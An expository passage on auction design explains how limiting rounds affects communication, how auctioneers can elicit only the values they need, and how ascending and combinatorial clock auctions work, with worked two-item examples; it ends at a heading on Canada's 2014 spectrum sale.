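The procedures discussed so far had no limit on the number of rounds. In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) asked how much of the saving in communication depends on this. In each round of their model, all bidders send a message at the same time, and everyone sees the messages before the next round. They liken one round to Hayek's central planner and several rounds to a market.

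In the simplest case, there are n bidders and n items, and each bidder wants any one item from a private list. To see what a second round adds, suppose 100 bidders each have a list of eleven items. Ten are on every list and the eleventh is on nobody else's, but bidders cannot tell which is which. If each bidder names a random item from its list, about nine name the item only they want and the rest compete for the ten shared ones, so the auctioneer can serve about 19 bidders. But everyone can also see from the messages which ten items are popular. In a second round, each bidder names the one item on its list that is not among those ten, and the auctioneer can serve all 100.

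For this kind of market, Dobzinski and colleagues prove that one-round procedures with short messages cannot do much better than a √n-approximation, even with randomness. With k rounds, messages of about log n bits are enough for an approximation on the order of n^(1/(k+1)). Ignoring constants, the approximation factor for a million bidders is 1,000 with one round, 100 with two and 10 with five. With a number of rounds proportional to log n, the result is as close to the maximum as the designer likes. The procedure is an auction in which unserved bidders repeatedly ask for a random item among their best items at current prices, and the price of each requested item rises.

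Extra rounds save much more communication in combinatorial auctions. Dobzinski and colleagues show that with XOS bidders and m items, a one-round procedure needs exponentially long messages to improve on an m^(1/4)-approximation by any fixed power of m. With polynomial communication, one round can achieve an approximation of about m^(1/3) for subadditive bidders, and k rounds can achieve about k·m^(1/(k+1)), both up to logarithmic factors. The 2-approximation with no limit on rounds uses polynomially many rounds.

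Researchers later studied how many rounds are necessary. In *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction*, Alon, Nisan and colleagues (2015) proved the first limit for more than one round, for the case where each bidder wants a single item. With r rounds and short messages, the approximation is no better than the order of n^(1/5^(r+1)), so the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as log log n. This limit is weak for any real market, since the expression is only about 1.1 with two rounds and a million bidders. Alon and colleagues believed the true figure was log n. *Rounds vs Communication Tradeoffs for Maximal Independent Sets* (2022) extended results of this kind to markets in which both sides can send messages, such as colleges and applicants.

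*Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (Assadi, 2017) nearly settled how many rounds XOS and subadditive bidders need for a good allocation. With r rounds and polynomial communication, the approximation factor cannot be better than about m^(1/(2r+1))/r. A constant factor therefore requires at least on the order of log m/log log m rounds, while log m rounds are enough for a factor that is a power of log m. The proof builds auctions that are hard for r rounds out of exponentially many smaller auctions that are hard for r − 1 rounds. Only one of the smaller auctions matters, and no bidder can tell which from its own valuation, so the bidders use up the first round finding out.

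When bidders have gross-substitutes valuations, several rounds reach the exact optimum with polynomial communication. Dobzinski and colleagues showed that one round needs exponential communication to do the same, but they left open how close it could come with polynomial communication. In October 2026, Qiu proved a limit in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* for two bidders with matroid-rank valuations, which are submodular valuations where each extra item adds either 0 or 1. All such valuations satisfy gross substitutes. A one-round procedure that guarantees more than 15/16 (about 94%) of the maximum welfare needs exponential communication. Qiu also gives a one-round procedure that guarantees about 77% with polynomial communication, so the best such guarantee lies between these figures.

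The matroid-rank result supports iterative auctions more directly than the general bound does, because the general bound applies to both sealed-bid and multi-round auctions and so gives a seller no reason to prefer either. The matroid-rank comparison keeps the bidders, their honesty and the welfare measure the same and changes only the number of rounds. The extra rounds reduce communication exponentially because bidders can respond to what others have said, not because the valuations have short descriptions.

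The comparison assumes that the auctioneer wants a guarantee for every combination of valuations. If bidders' valuations are drawn independently from probability distributions that everyone knows, one round can do well even with subadditive bidders. Dobzinski and colleagues describe an auction in which each bidder uses this knowledge to choose one bid per item, and each item goes to the highest bidder. The bids take on the order of m log m bits, and expected welfare is at least half the maximum. The guarantee does not cover correlated valuations, which can arise when several phone companies expect demand to grow in the same cities.

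## How can an auctioneer ask only for the values it needs?

In an auction with several rounds, the auctioneer can ask one question at a time, choose each question based on earlier answers, and stop once it can prove that no other allocation is better. Computer scientists call this preference elicitation.

### Searching down from the bidders' favourites

Conen and Sandholm developed a method that needs only two kinds of question. The auctioneer asks a bidder to name the next bundle in its order of preference, starting with its favourite, and asks what that bundle is worth.

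The auctioneer first considers giving every bidder its favourite bundle. If those bundles overlap, it considers the combinations in which one bidder moves one step down its ranking. It keeps trying the most valuable combination it has not yet tried until it finds one without an overlap. This allocation is efficient because every combination worth more contains an overlap, and moving further down the rankings never raises the total value.

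In the original two-item example, bidder 1 values AB at 8, A at 4 and B at 3, and bidder 2 values AB at 9, B at 6 and A at 1. The search takes five steps.

| Step | Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 2 gets | Total value | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | AB | 17 | no |
| 2 | AB | B | 14 | no |
| 3 | A | AB | 13 | no |
| 4 | B | AB | 12 | no |
| 5 | A | B | 10 | yes |

The search saves nothing here, because the auctioneer ends up learning all six values. After step 2, it has to consider giving bidder 1 the pair and bidder 2 its third-ranked bundle. That bundle could be worth as much as 6, for a total of 14, so the auctioneer must ask for its value before trying the combination worth 13. For the same reason, it asks for bidder 1's third value after step 3.

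The auctioneer can ask far fewer questions when bidders want different things. Suppose bidder 1 only wants A, bidder 2 only wants B, and both name the smaller bundle first when two are worth the same. Their favourites do not overlap, so the auctioneer can stop after asking each bidder which bundle they rank first, without learning any values. The VCG payments are zero because neither bidder takes anything the other wants.

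Conen and Sandholm prove that their search is hard to improve on. Any procedure that works with rankings and always finds the best allocation must check whether each combination worth more than that allocation is possible, because any possible one would win. Their search checks those combinations and one possible allocation, and makes unnecessary checks only when an impossible combination ties with the best allocation. Another deterministic procedure with the same information may therefore make fewer checks in a particular auction with ties, but none can make fewer than every version of the search in every auction.

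They prove a similar result for a procedure in which the auctioneer never asks for the value of an impossible combination. The auctioneer uses the rankings to discard any allocation that is worse for the bidders than another possible one, then compares the values of the rest. In the example, the auctioneer discards giving B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2, since each prefers the other item. Comparing the other three allocations takes four values instead of six. No procedure that values only possible allocations can work with fewer valuations of this kind. Both results count combinations of bundles rather than questions, and a single answer can be used in many combinations.

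The best-first search also gives the auctioneer the VCG payments without asking for more values. Bidder 1's payment depends on the best allocation without bidder 1, which gives AB to bidder 2 for a value of 9. Adding bidder 1's winning bundle, A, produces the impossible combination from step 3, worth 13. In general, if the other bidders could do better without a winner, their improved allocation plus the winner's bundle is worth more than the efficient allocation, so the auctioneer has already valued it during the search. Here the payments are 9 − 6 = 3 and 8 − 4 = 4, the same as under full revelation.

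The method's weak point is the ranking question, because a bidder may have to value and sort all its bundles before it can say which comes fifth. Hudson and Sandholm consider such questions somewhat unrealistic for this reason. Even when the method reduces what bidders disclose, they may still have to value every bundle.

The search also performs poorly with many bidders. With four items and two bidders, 16 of the 256 combinations of ranks allocate all the items. With six bidders, only 1,296 of nearly 17 million do, so the search goes through many more impossible combinations before it finds a possible one. In Hudson and Sandholm's simulations, the savings shrank as the number of bidders grew.

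### Keeping bounds on every value

Hudson and Sandholm also tested methods that don't use rankings. The auctioneer records a lower and an upper bound on each bidder's value for each bundle. By free disposal, a bidder's value for a bundle is a lower bound for every bundle that contains it and an upper bound for every bundle it contains, so one answer can tighten many bounds. The auctioneer also lists all n^m ways of allocating the items and drops an allocation when the bounds show that another is worth at least as much.

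Suppose the auctioneer in the two-item example has asked both bidders for their values for AB, bidder 1 for its value for A, and bidder 2 for its value for B. It knows that giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 is worth 10, which is more than giving both items to either bidder. Only the reverse split could be worth more, since bidder 1 might value B at up to 8 and bidder 2 might value A at up to 9. If the auctioneer now asks bidder 2 for its value for A and the answer is 1, the reverse split is worth at most 8 + 1 = 9, so the auctioneer can stop without asking bidder 1 about B.

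Comparisons can replace some values. Instead of asking bidder 2 what A is worth, the auctioneer could ask each bidder which single item it prefers. Bidder 1 prefers A and bidder 2 prefers B, so giving B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2 would be worse for both. The auctioneer then needs only four values and two comparisons. Comparisons alone would not be enough, because they don't show whether an item is worth more to one bidder than to another.

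It seems sensible to ask bidders only about bundles they could still win, but Hudson and Sandholm found exceptions. One has this form, with three items and three allocations left on the list:

| Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 2 gets | Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | BC | 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 to 150 |
| B | AC | 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 to 150 |
| nothing | ABC | 0 | 100 | 100 |

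Bidder 1 can no longer win AB, because bidder 2 has no use for C alone and the total would be at most 100. But suppose the auctioneer asks bidder 1 about AB anyway, and bidder 1 answers 40. Then A and B are worth at most 40 each to bidder 1, so the first two allocations are worth at most 90 and bidder 2 should get everything. That one answer settles the outcome, whereas asking only about bundles that bidder 1 could still win would have taken two answers, one for A and one for B.

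When the auctioneer picks its questions at random, such cases can at most double the expected number of questions, but the restriction usually helps far more than that.

The auctioneer can hardly avoid asking each bidder for its value for the complete set of items. Until it has an upper bound on that value, it cannot rule out giving the bidder everything. If it can use only value queries and assumes only free disposal, it can get this bound only by asking for the value itself. Hudson and Sandholm prove that there is always an optimal sequence of value queries that asks every bidder this question.

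### How much did the questions save in simulations?

Hudson and Sandholm tested these methods on artificial bidders because no real valuations were publicly available, and records of past auctions would have contained only the bids people chose to make. Existing generators of test auctions were also unsuitable because they produced bidders who wanted few bundles and so had little to report.

The tests used a custom generator that went through each bidder's bundles in random order. It drew each value at random from the range that free disposal and the earlier draws allowed, up to a maximum of ten million. The valuations contained both complements and substitutes. Each figure was an average over ten auctions, which were the same for every method. Most tests had either two bidders and up to ten items, or four items and up to six bidders.

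Asking for values in random order, and skipping only those the auctioneer could already infer, saved almost no questions. The theoretical guarantee is also weak. With two bidders and ten items there are 2,046 values, and even if 100 perfectly chosen questions would be enough, random questioning is only guaranteed to need no more than 2,027 on average.

Random questions worked much better when the auctioneer asked only about bundles that the bidder could still win. With ten items, the auctioneer needed 17% of all the values. That share fell as the number of items grew, and it stayed level or fell as bidders joined.

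The auctioneer did worse with a seemingly cleverer rule, which was to ask about the bundle that appeared in the most remaining allocations. This rule required either all the values or about half of them, depending on how ties were broken.

Adding comparisons brought a modest improvement. Hudson and Sandholm assumed that making a comparison takes a bidder a tenth as much effort as reporting a value, and alternated between the two kinds of question. With two bidders and ten items, the average effort was equivalent to reporting 324 values, against 361 when the auctioneer asked only for values and 2,046 for full revelation. The size of the improvement depends on how much effort a comparison is assumed to take. Comparisons also let the auctioneer rule out allocations when bidders cannot freely dispose of unwanted items. In that case, an auctioneer that asks only for values has to ask for all of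 them.

Bidders can often estimate a value roughly with little effort, so the researchers also let the auctioneer ask for tighter bounds instead of exact values. In their model, a quarter of the work needed for an exact bound is enough to show that a bundle worth 8 is worth at least 4, or at most 12. With two bidders and eight items, finding exact bounds for every bundle would have taken 1,020 units of work. The auctioneer needed only rough estimates for most bundles and found the best allocation with an average of 230 units, or 172 when it could also ask for comparisons.

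These large savings came from small auctions. The program stored every possible allocation, and some runs with ten items took more than two days. Even if the share of values needed fell to 1% at twenty items, two bidders would still have to answer more than 20,000 questions between them. An auctioneer could also still face hard cases, since Nisan and Segal's worst-case bound applies to any way of choosing questions. Nobody knows how closely the random valuations resemble those of a haulier or a phone company. The generator imposed only free disposal, so real bidders with more regular values might be easier to question, but only if the auctioneer knew what regularities to look for.

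Calculating VCG payments can require more questions, because with three or more bidders the auctioneer must also find the best allocation without each bidder in turn. Hudson and Sandholm estimate that this multiplies the number of questions by at most about n, the number of bidders, even if no answer can be reused.

### Finding the best split without learning the valuations

Computer scientists had already studied how to identify an unknown function by asking questions about it, a field known as query learning. A membership query asks for the function's value at one point. If the function is a valuation, this is a value query. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) point out that a learner wants the whole function, while an auctioneer only wants the best way to divide the items.

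An auctioneer can sometimes find the best allocation by asking for far fewer values than the bidders' full valuations contain. In one example, a collector would pay $100 for a complete set but no more than $50 if any item were missing, and a rival would pay at most $50 for the complete set. No split can be worth more than $100, so the collector should get the whole set. With twenty items, the auctioneer can establish this with 22 value queries, asking each bidder for the value of the complete set and the collector for the value of the set without each item in turn. The two full valuations contain more than two million values.

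The gap can be large even when valuations have short descriptions. Suppose a bidder values any bundle of at least k items at 1 and any smaller bundle at 0, except for one bundle of exactly k items that is also worth 0. With sixteen items, finding the exception can take at least 11,440 value queries. If both bidders have valuations of this type, eight queries are enough to allocate the items:

1. Five queries find bidder 1's k by repeatedly halving the range.
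2. Two more find two bundles of k items that bidder 1 accepts, since at most one bundle of that size can be the exception.
3. The last asks whether bidder 2 accepts the items left over from the first bundle. If so, both bidders are satisfied. If not, the auctioneer gives bidder 1 the second bundle and bidder 2 the rest.

The second split is the best available even if bidder 2 rejects it too. In that case bidder 2 needs more items than bidder 1 can spare, so no allocation satisfies both.

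### Valuations that value queries can reveal

For some kinds of valuation, the auctioneer can work out every value from a few queries. In *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm study valuations that can be written as a formula in which each item appears only once. In the simplest version, the formula contains only sums and maximums, and the auctioneer asks for the value of each item and each pair of items.

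Suppose A is worth 5, B is worth 3 and C is worth 4. AB is worth 8, AC is worth 5 and BC is worth 4. The values of A and B add up, but C is an alternative to either. The formula must therefore be the larger of A + B and C, so all three items together are worth 8. With twenty items, 210 answers are enough to work out all 1,048,575 values. The researchers extend the method to formulas that also require several items together, such as a flight and a hotel room, and the number of queries still grows only with the square of the number of items.

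Other bidders need tools for various tasks. A drug company, for example, might need a particular set of patents for each medicine, and value a collection of patents at the total value of the medicines it could make with them. The auctioneer starts with all the patents and removes them one by one, putting a patent back if the value would otherwise drop to zero. This leaves the set for one medicine. The auctioneer then subtracts that medicine's value from later answers and looks for the next. With five medicines and twenty patents, this takes roughly 100 queries.

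A bidder could in principle send such a formula in one message. Zinkevich and colleagues argue that people usually cannot state a formula that fully captures their preferences, but can say what a particular bundle is worth. The auctioneer must still know what kind of formula to expect. If the true values differ from a formula of sums and maximums by up to $1, a modified method guarantees only that its estimate for a bundle of twenty items is within $121.

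### Learning XOR bids

Even a short list of XOR bids can be hard for an auctioneer to discover. Blum and colleagues arrange the items in a square grid. One bidder accepts any complete row, and the other accepts any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so these bids alone never allow both bidders to win. The researchers then toss a coin for each item, adding the bundle of all the heads to the row bidder's list and the bundle of all the tails to the column bidder's list. Only this division of the items satisfies both bidders.

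The auctioneer learns nothing new about the row bidder by asking about a bundle that contains a complete row. Any other bundle lacks at least one item from every row, and the bidder accepts it only if all the missing items are tails. In a grid with 30 rows and 30 columns, the chance of this is at most one in a billion, so the auctioneer needs more than 500 million value queries on average. Demand queries that price each item separately do not help enough, because the hidden bundle contains about half the items and is almost never cheaper than the cheapest row. Even with both types of query, the auctioneer needs more than 17 million queries. Each bidder could instead have sent its whole valuation as 31 XOR bids.

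The auctioneer can remove the difficulty by asking a stronger question. In *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004), the auctioneer can set a separate price for each bundle and propose an allocation. Each bidder either accepts its proposed bundle at those prices or names one it would rather buy.

The auctioneer keeps a provisional list of XOR bids for each bidder. It finds the best allocation for these lists, calculates supporting prices, and asks each bidder whether it prefers another bundle at those prices. If every bidder accepts its proposed bundle, the prices prove that the allocation is efficient. If a bidder names another bundle, the provisional value of either that bundle or the proposed one must be wrong, and the auctioneer finds out which by asking the bidder for its values for the two bundles.

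Suppose bidder 1 wants A and B together and values them at 10. Bidder 2 has two XOR bids, 6 for C and 9 for BD. The auctioneer starts with empty lists, sets every price to zero and offers all four items to bidder 1. Bidder 2 names ABCD, which it values at 9, not 0 as the empty list implied. The auctioneer then removes items one at a time, putting an item back if the value drops. Only removing B or D lowers the value, so the auctioneer adds a bid of 9 on BD to its list for bidder 2.

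The auctioneer next offers BD to bidder 2 and AC to bidder 1, still for nothing. Bidder 1 names ABCD, and the same steps uncover bidder 1's bid of 10 on AB. Finally, the auctioneer offers AB to bidder 1 and CD to bidder 2. It charges bidder 1 a price of 9 for any bundle containing AB and bidder 2 a price of 9 for any bundle containing BD, and all other bundles are free. Both bidders accept, and the allocation is worth 16. The auctioneer has used eleven value queries instead of thirty, and its list for bidder 2 still lacks the bid on C.

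Each correction uncovers one genuine bid and takes at most m + 2 value queries for m items, so a bidder with 50 XOR bids on twenty items answers at most 1,100. In the 30-by-30 grid, the two bidders together would answer fewer than 56,000 value queries. The number of proposals is at most one more than the total number of bids on all the lists. Each proposal is also short, because the auctioneer can describe a bidder's prices by sending that bidder's provisional list and one number to subtract from every value.

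Lahaie and Parkes conclude that the auctioneer can elicit XOR bids with communication that is polynomial in the number of items, the number of bidders and the length of the bidders' valuations when written as XOR bids. This does not contradict Nisan and Segal's bound, which depends only on the numbers of items and bidders. For an additive valuation, which needs an XOR bid for every bundle, the procedure may have to uncover most of the bids.

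The same approach works with any other format for which a suitable learning algorithm exists, and the auctioneer can use a different algorithm for each bidder. For instance, the majority valuation for twenty items takes 184,756 XOR bids to express, but an algorithm by Nick Littlestone can learn it with at most about 9,300 demand queries. The auctioneer must know in advance that the threshold is ten.

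Sending a complete report in one message is also polynomial by this measure and takes a single question. Lahaie and Parkes see two advantages in asking gradually. Bidders do not have to translate their preferences into the auctioneer's format, and they reveal everything only in the worst case. These advantages matter most to a bidder who can easily answer questions about its values but cannot easily describe them. They matter less to a bidder who must plan a new delivery network to value each bundle, since a single demand query may take as much work as a full report.

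## How do rising prices replace full reports?

An auctioneer can use rising prices to generate its questions instead of choosing each one separately. It posts prices, asks each bidder which bundle they want at those prices, and raises the prices of items that more than one bidder wants. Each round then amounts to one demand query per bidder. While prices are low, bidders can ask for large bundles without much thought. They need to compare bundles carefully only when prices approach the level at which the items will sell.

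The guarantees for such auctions assume sincere bidding, which means a bidder asks in every round for whatever would give it the highest utility at the current prices.

### Rising item prices in the two-item example

In the original two-item example, bidder 1 values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 8, and bidder 2 values them at 1, 6 and 9. Suppose both prices start at zero, and the price of an item rises by 1 whenever both bidders want it. A bidder indifferent between two bundles asks for the smaller one.

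| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Bidder 1 wants | Bidder 2 wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | AB | AB |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | AB | AB |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | AB | AB |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | AB | B |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | A | B |

In round 4, bidder 2 gives up A because A costs 3 and would add only 9 − 6 = 3 to the value of B. After that, only the price of B rises. In round 5, bidder 1 gives up B because B costs 4 and would add only 8 − 4 = 4 to the value of A. The auction ends with the efficient allocation, and the payments, 3 and 4, happen to equal the VCG payments.

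The auctioneer never finds out that bidder 2 would have paid 6 for B. It learns that bidder 2 values A alone less than B, but not how much less.

Rising prices can also save bidders the work of finding out their values. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) gives an example with three items. Bidder 1 will pay 100 for one particular pair, but its rivals don't know which. Bidders 2 and 3 value each item separately, at between 2 and 12, and each must spend c per item to work out its value. In a sealed-bid VCG auction, they must value all three items in advance, at a total cost of 6c. In an ascending auction, bidder 1's opening bid shows which pair it wants, so the other two investigate only the remaining item, at a total cost of 2c. This works only if they know that bidder 1 will outbid them for its pair.

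### What rising item prices can miss

Gradually rising item prices lead to an efficient or very nearly efficient allocation if the items are substitutes for every bidder. They may also do so when there are complements, as in the example above, but Blumrosen and Nisan's *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions* shows that they can fail with only two items.

| | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
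| Bidder 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Bidder 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The efficient allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a welfare of 2.8. The opposite split is worth 2.6. Suppose the auctioneer knows every value except bidder 1's values for A alone and B alone, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

As long as both items cost less than 1, bidder 1 asks for the pair, because the second item adds more than 1 to its value. To learn anything, the auctioneer must raise one of the prices, say A's, above 1. Bidder 1 will then never ask for A alone, because A costs more than it is worth by itself and its price cannot come down. The auctioneer can therefore learn about only one of the two values, so it cannot tell which item bidder 1 should get. Quoting different item prices to the two bidders does not help, since the missing information is all about bidder 1.

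The average loss in this example is less than 2% if each unknown value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Larger auctions can lose much more in the worst case. Blumrosen and Nisan prove that, with n bidders and m items, no auction with rising item prices can guarantee an approximation factor better than the smaller of n/4 and √m/4. With 20 bidders and 400 items, such an auction can't guarantee more than a fifth of the maximum welfare. The bound is uninformative for auctions with up to four bidders or up to sixteen items.

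An auctioneer could restart from zero and raise the prices in a different order, but may need exponentially many restarts. The difficulty is that prices can only rise. If they can also fall, item prices are enough to find the efficient allocation, though finding it may take a huge number of queries.

Pricing each bundle separately does not solve the problem if every bidder faces the same prices. Suppose bidder 1 will pay 2 for AC or BD and 0.8 for CD, while bidder 2 will pay 2 for AB or CD and 0.6 for BD. Only one of them can get a bundle worth 2, so the auctioneer has to compare the 0.8 with the 0.6. Bidder 1 won't ask for CD until BD costs more than 1, and at that price bidder 2 will never ask for BD, so the auctioneer doesn't learn the 0.6. Raising the price of CD first hides the 0.8 in the same way. For general valuations, an ascending auction therefore needs prices that differ between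 bundles and between bidders.

### An ascending package auction

David Parkes and Lyle Ungar designed an auction with such prices, called iBundle. Ausubel and Milgrom analysed an auction that works in the same way when bidders are sincere. In the version of iBundle with personal prices, each round has three steps:

1. Each bidder makes XOR bids, at its own current prices, on all the bundles that would give it the highest utility.
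2. The auctioneer finds the compatible bids with the highest total, accepting at most one from each bidder.
3. If every bidder that is still competing has won something, the auction ends and the winners pay their bids. Otherwise, each losing bidder's prices rise by a fixed increment on the bundles it has just bid on.

In the two-item example, suppose the increment is 1 and bidder 1 wins the opening tie. In later ties, the auctioneer prefers an allocation with more winners and otherwise keeps the previous one. The table shows some of the fifteen rounds.

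| Round | Bidder 1's bids | Bidder 2's bids | Provisional winner | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB 0 | AB 0 | Bidder 1 | 0 |
| 2 | AB 0 | AB 1 | Bidder 2 | 1 |
| 4 | AB 2 | AB 1 | Bidder 1 | 2 |
| 6 | AB 2 | AB 3, B 0 | Bidder 2 | 3 |
| 8 | AB 4, A 0 | AB 3, B 0 | Bidder 1 | 4 |
| 11 | AB 5, A 1, B 0 | AB 5, B 2 | Bidder 2 | 5 |
| 14 | AB 6, A 2, B 1 | AB 7, B 4 | Bidder 2 | 7 |
| 15 | AB 7, A 3, B 2 | AB 7, B 4 | Both: A to 1, B to 2 | 7 |

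At first the bidders bid only on the pair, outbidding each other. By round 6, the price of the pair is so high that bidder 2 would gain no more from buying it than from getting B for free, so bidder 2 starts bidding on B as well. Bidder 1 starts bidding on A in round 8 for the same reason. In round 15, the bids of 3 on A and 4 on B together match the best bid on the pair, and the auction ends with the winners paying their VCG payments.

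Parkes breaks every tie in favor of the previous allocation. With that rule, the auction would last one more round and bidder 1 would pay 4 instead of 3. A smaller increment would reduce the difference.

Equivalently, each bidder i insists on a profit πᵢ, which starts at its value for the complete set. The bidder bids vᵢ(S) − πᵢ on every bundle S worth at least πᵢ, and lowers πᵢ by one increment each time it loses. The auctioneer therefore learns the differences between a bidder's values before it learns the values themselves. By round 15, it knows that the pair is worth 4 more than A to bidder 1, but not that the pair is worth 8. Bidder 2 never bids on A.

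Losing bidders get much less protection. A bidder that keeps losing lowers its required profit almost to zero, and by then it is bidding nearly its full value on every bundle it values. With twenty items, that could mean more than a million bids.

Apart from rounding, the final prices are supporting prices, so the allocation is efficient. Parkes shows that with an increment of ε, welfare falls short of the maximum by at most 3ε times the smaller of m and n. In the example, an increment of 1 allows a loss of up to 6 out of 10. An increment of 0.01 reduces the possible loss to 0.06, but the auction then takes 1,401 rounds.

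Software that bids on the bidders' behalf can finish that many rounds in moments. But it needs their values, and if they have to enter all of them at the start, the auction becomes a sealed-bid auction with full revelation. Parkes suggests letting bidders enter partial or approximate values, and prompting them for more only when the software cannot work out the next bid.

### Reaching the VCG payments

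With small increments and sincere bidding, iBundle ends at the VCG payments if each bidder adds less to welfare when more of the others are present. This condition holds when bidders view the items as substitutes. It also holds whenever there are only two bidders, so the two-item example reaches the VCG payments despite its complements. When the condition holds, sincere bidding is an ex post equilibrium.

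The condition fails in this example from *Ascending Price Vickrey Auctions For General Valuations* (Mishra and Parkes, 2004). Each cell gives the bidder's value, followed by a price used below.

| | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 |
| Bidder 3 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 |

Bidder 1 should get A and bidder 2 should get B. Their VCG payments are 0 and 2. But bidder 3 will pay up to 4 for the pair, so it will keep bidding until the other two together offer at least 4. If winners pay their final bids, they pay at least twice the VCG total.

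Sven de Vries, James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra proved that if even one bidder's valuation violates the substitutes condition, no ascending auction in which winners pay their final prices can guarantee the VCG outcome. Lamy proves a stronger result in *Ascending auctions*. When bidders do not meet a similar condition, a standard ascending auction with truthful bidding cannot always reach the supporting prices that are best for the bidders, even when some supporting prices would give everyone their VCG utility.

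Mishra and Parkes get around the problem by giving winners a discount at the end. Their auction continues until it reaches universal equilibrium prices. These support an efficient allocation among all the bidders, and would also support one among the remaining bidders if any single bidder left. The auctioneer then charges a winner

price of its bundle − (R − R₋ᵢ),

where R is the highest revenue available at these prices and R₋ᵢ is the highest revenue available without bidder i.

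The prices in the table are universal. The highest revenue is 2 + 4 = 6, and it falls to 4 if either winner leaves. Bidder 1 therefore pays 2 − (6 − 4) = 0 and bidder 2 pays 4 − (6 − 4) = 2, which are the VCG payments. The auctioneer knows bidder 3's exact values, because bidder 3's prices have risen to them, but it still does not know that the winners valued their items at 3 and 6.

Mishra and Parkes also prove that the auctioneer cannot always work out the VCG payments from supporting prices that are not universal. The auction may need further rounds to reach universal prices, and bidders' answers in those rounds affect only the payments. When the VCG payments are in the core, the lowest supporting prices are already universal, so no extra rounds are needed.

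With n bidders, Lawrence Ausubel's earlier design for substitutes avoids bundle prices by running n + 1 sequences of item prices, one with all the bidders and one with each bidder left out in turn. Most of these sequences only calculate somebody else's payment, so bidders have no reason to answer carefully in them. Lahaie and Lubin (2026), in *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*, combine the information in a single sequence. They convert the linear programme for ordinary supporting prices into one for universal prices, which the auctioneer solves step by step using the bidders' answers.

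If the original prices are simple, the universal prices stay fairly simple too. For substitutes, n(n + m) numbers are enough to describe them. With ten bidders and twenty items, that is 300 numbers, compared with more than ten million separate bundle prices. Lahaie and Lubin tested the method on a simulated auction of central-bank loans, based on summary statistics from the Bank of England. With rising prices, the method took as many rounds as an auction that found only ordinary supporting prices, and needed about a tenth as many demand queries as the method with several price sequences. The loans had simple, substitutable values, so the test gives little evidence of how the method would perform with complements.

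### The cost of richer prices

In the two-item example, the auction with common item prices took five rounds and the one with personal bundle prices took fifteen, although both used an increment of 1. *Rate of Price Discovery in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Abernethy, Lahaie and Telgarsky, 2015) finds the same trade-off between price detail and speed in a broad class of auctions. Its limits on the number of rounds needed to balance supply and demand are higher for more detailed prices.

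The auctioneer does not have to announce every bundle's price. In iBundle, only bundles that have received losing bids need an explicit price, and the other prices follow from free disposal. But in Nisan and Segal's hardest cases, the auction still collects a full valuation, a little at a time.

Each round also requires the auctioneer to solve a winner determination problem, and the bidders' managers may have to approve new offers. To reduce the number of rounds, designers can use larger price increments, at some risk to efficiency, or raise prices for a more carefully chosen group of bidders. Parkes expects the second approach to need fewer rounds but considers it harder to explain to bidders. Software that predicts demand can also help. Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite tests in which it cut the average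 from 21.3 rounds to 4.5.

### The combinatorial clock auction

Spectrum regulators have often used the combinatorial clock auction, a compromise between item prices and package bids. Industry Canada's *700 MHz Spectrum Auction FAQs* (2014) describe the version the Canadian government used.

The auction begins with clock rounds. The regulator posts a price for each licence, and each bidder names the one package it wants at those prices. Prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply, and the clock rounds end when no excess demand remains. A sealed supplementary round follows, in which bidders can raise their earlier bids and add bids on other packages. Software then picks the compatible set of bids with the highest total from both stages. Winners pay enough that no rival has offered more for their licences. Finally, winners of interchangeable licences can bid for specific frequencies.

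The supplementary round is a partial form of direct revelation that can supply information the clock rounds do not reveal. In Blumrosen and Nisan's two-item example, bidder 2 always asks for the cheaper item, so the two prices rise together. Once both are above 1, bidder 1 drops out without ever having asked for either item on its own. It can then report in the supplementary round that A is worth 0.8 to it and B is worth 0.6. If bidder 2 also bids its full values, the auctioneer finds the allocation worth 2.8. If bidder 1 leaves out those two bids, the auctioneer cannot serve both bidders, and welfare is 2.

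Missing bids can also change the payments even when the allocation is efficient. In the original two-item example, the five clock rounds produce the efficient allocation. Bidder 1's highest bids in those rounds are 6 for the pair and 3 for A, and bidder 2's are 4 for the pair and 4 for B. The table shows what the winners would pay after different supplementary bids. VCG and core-selecting payments are the same here.

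| Supplementary bids | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full values for every bundle | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Full values for the winning bundles only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

As in a sealed-bid VCG auction, the seller depends on losing bids that the bidders have little reason to make.

Activity rules discourage bidders from hiding their demand during the clock rounds and making their serious bids at the end. A simple rule gives each licence a number of points and does not let a bidder increase the total points of the licences it bids for as prices rise. In Canada, points roughly reflected a licence's value, and bidders had to deposit $130,000 for each point they wanted to be able to use.

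Other rules require a bidder's choices to be consistent with some valuation. In round 5 of the example, bidder 2 chose B rather than the pair when adding A would have cost 3. Under such a rule, its supplementary bid on the pair could exceed its bid on B by at most 3. Its true values are 9 for the pair and 6 for B, a difference of exactly 3, so the rule still allows it to bid honestly.

### Canada's 2014 spectrum sale

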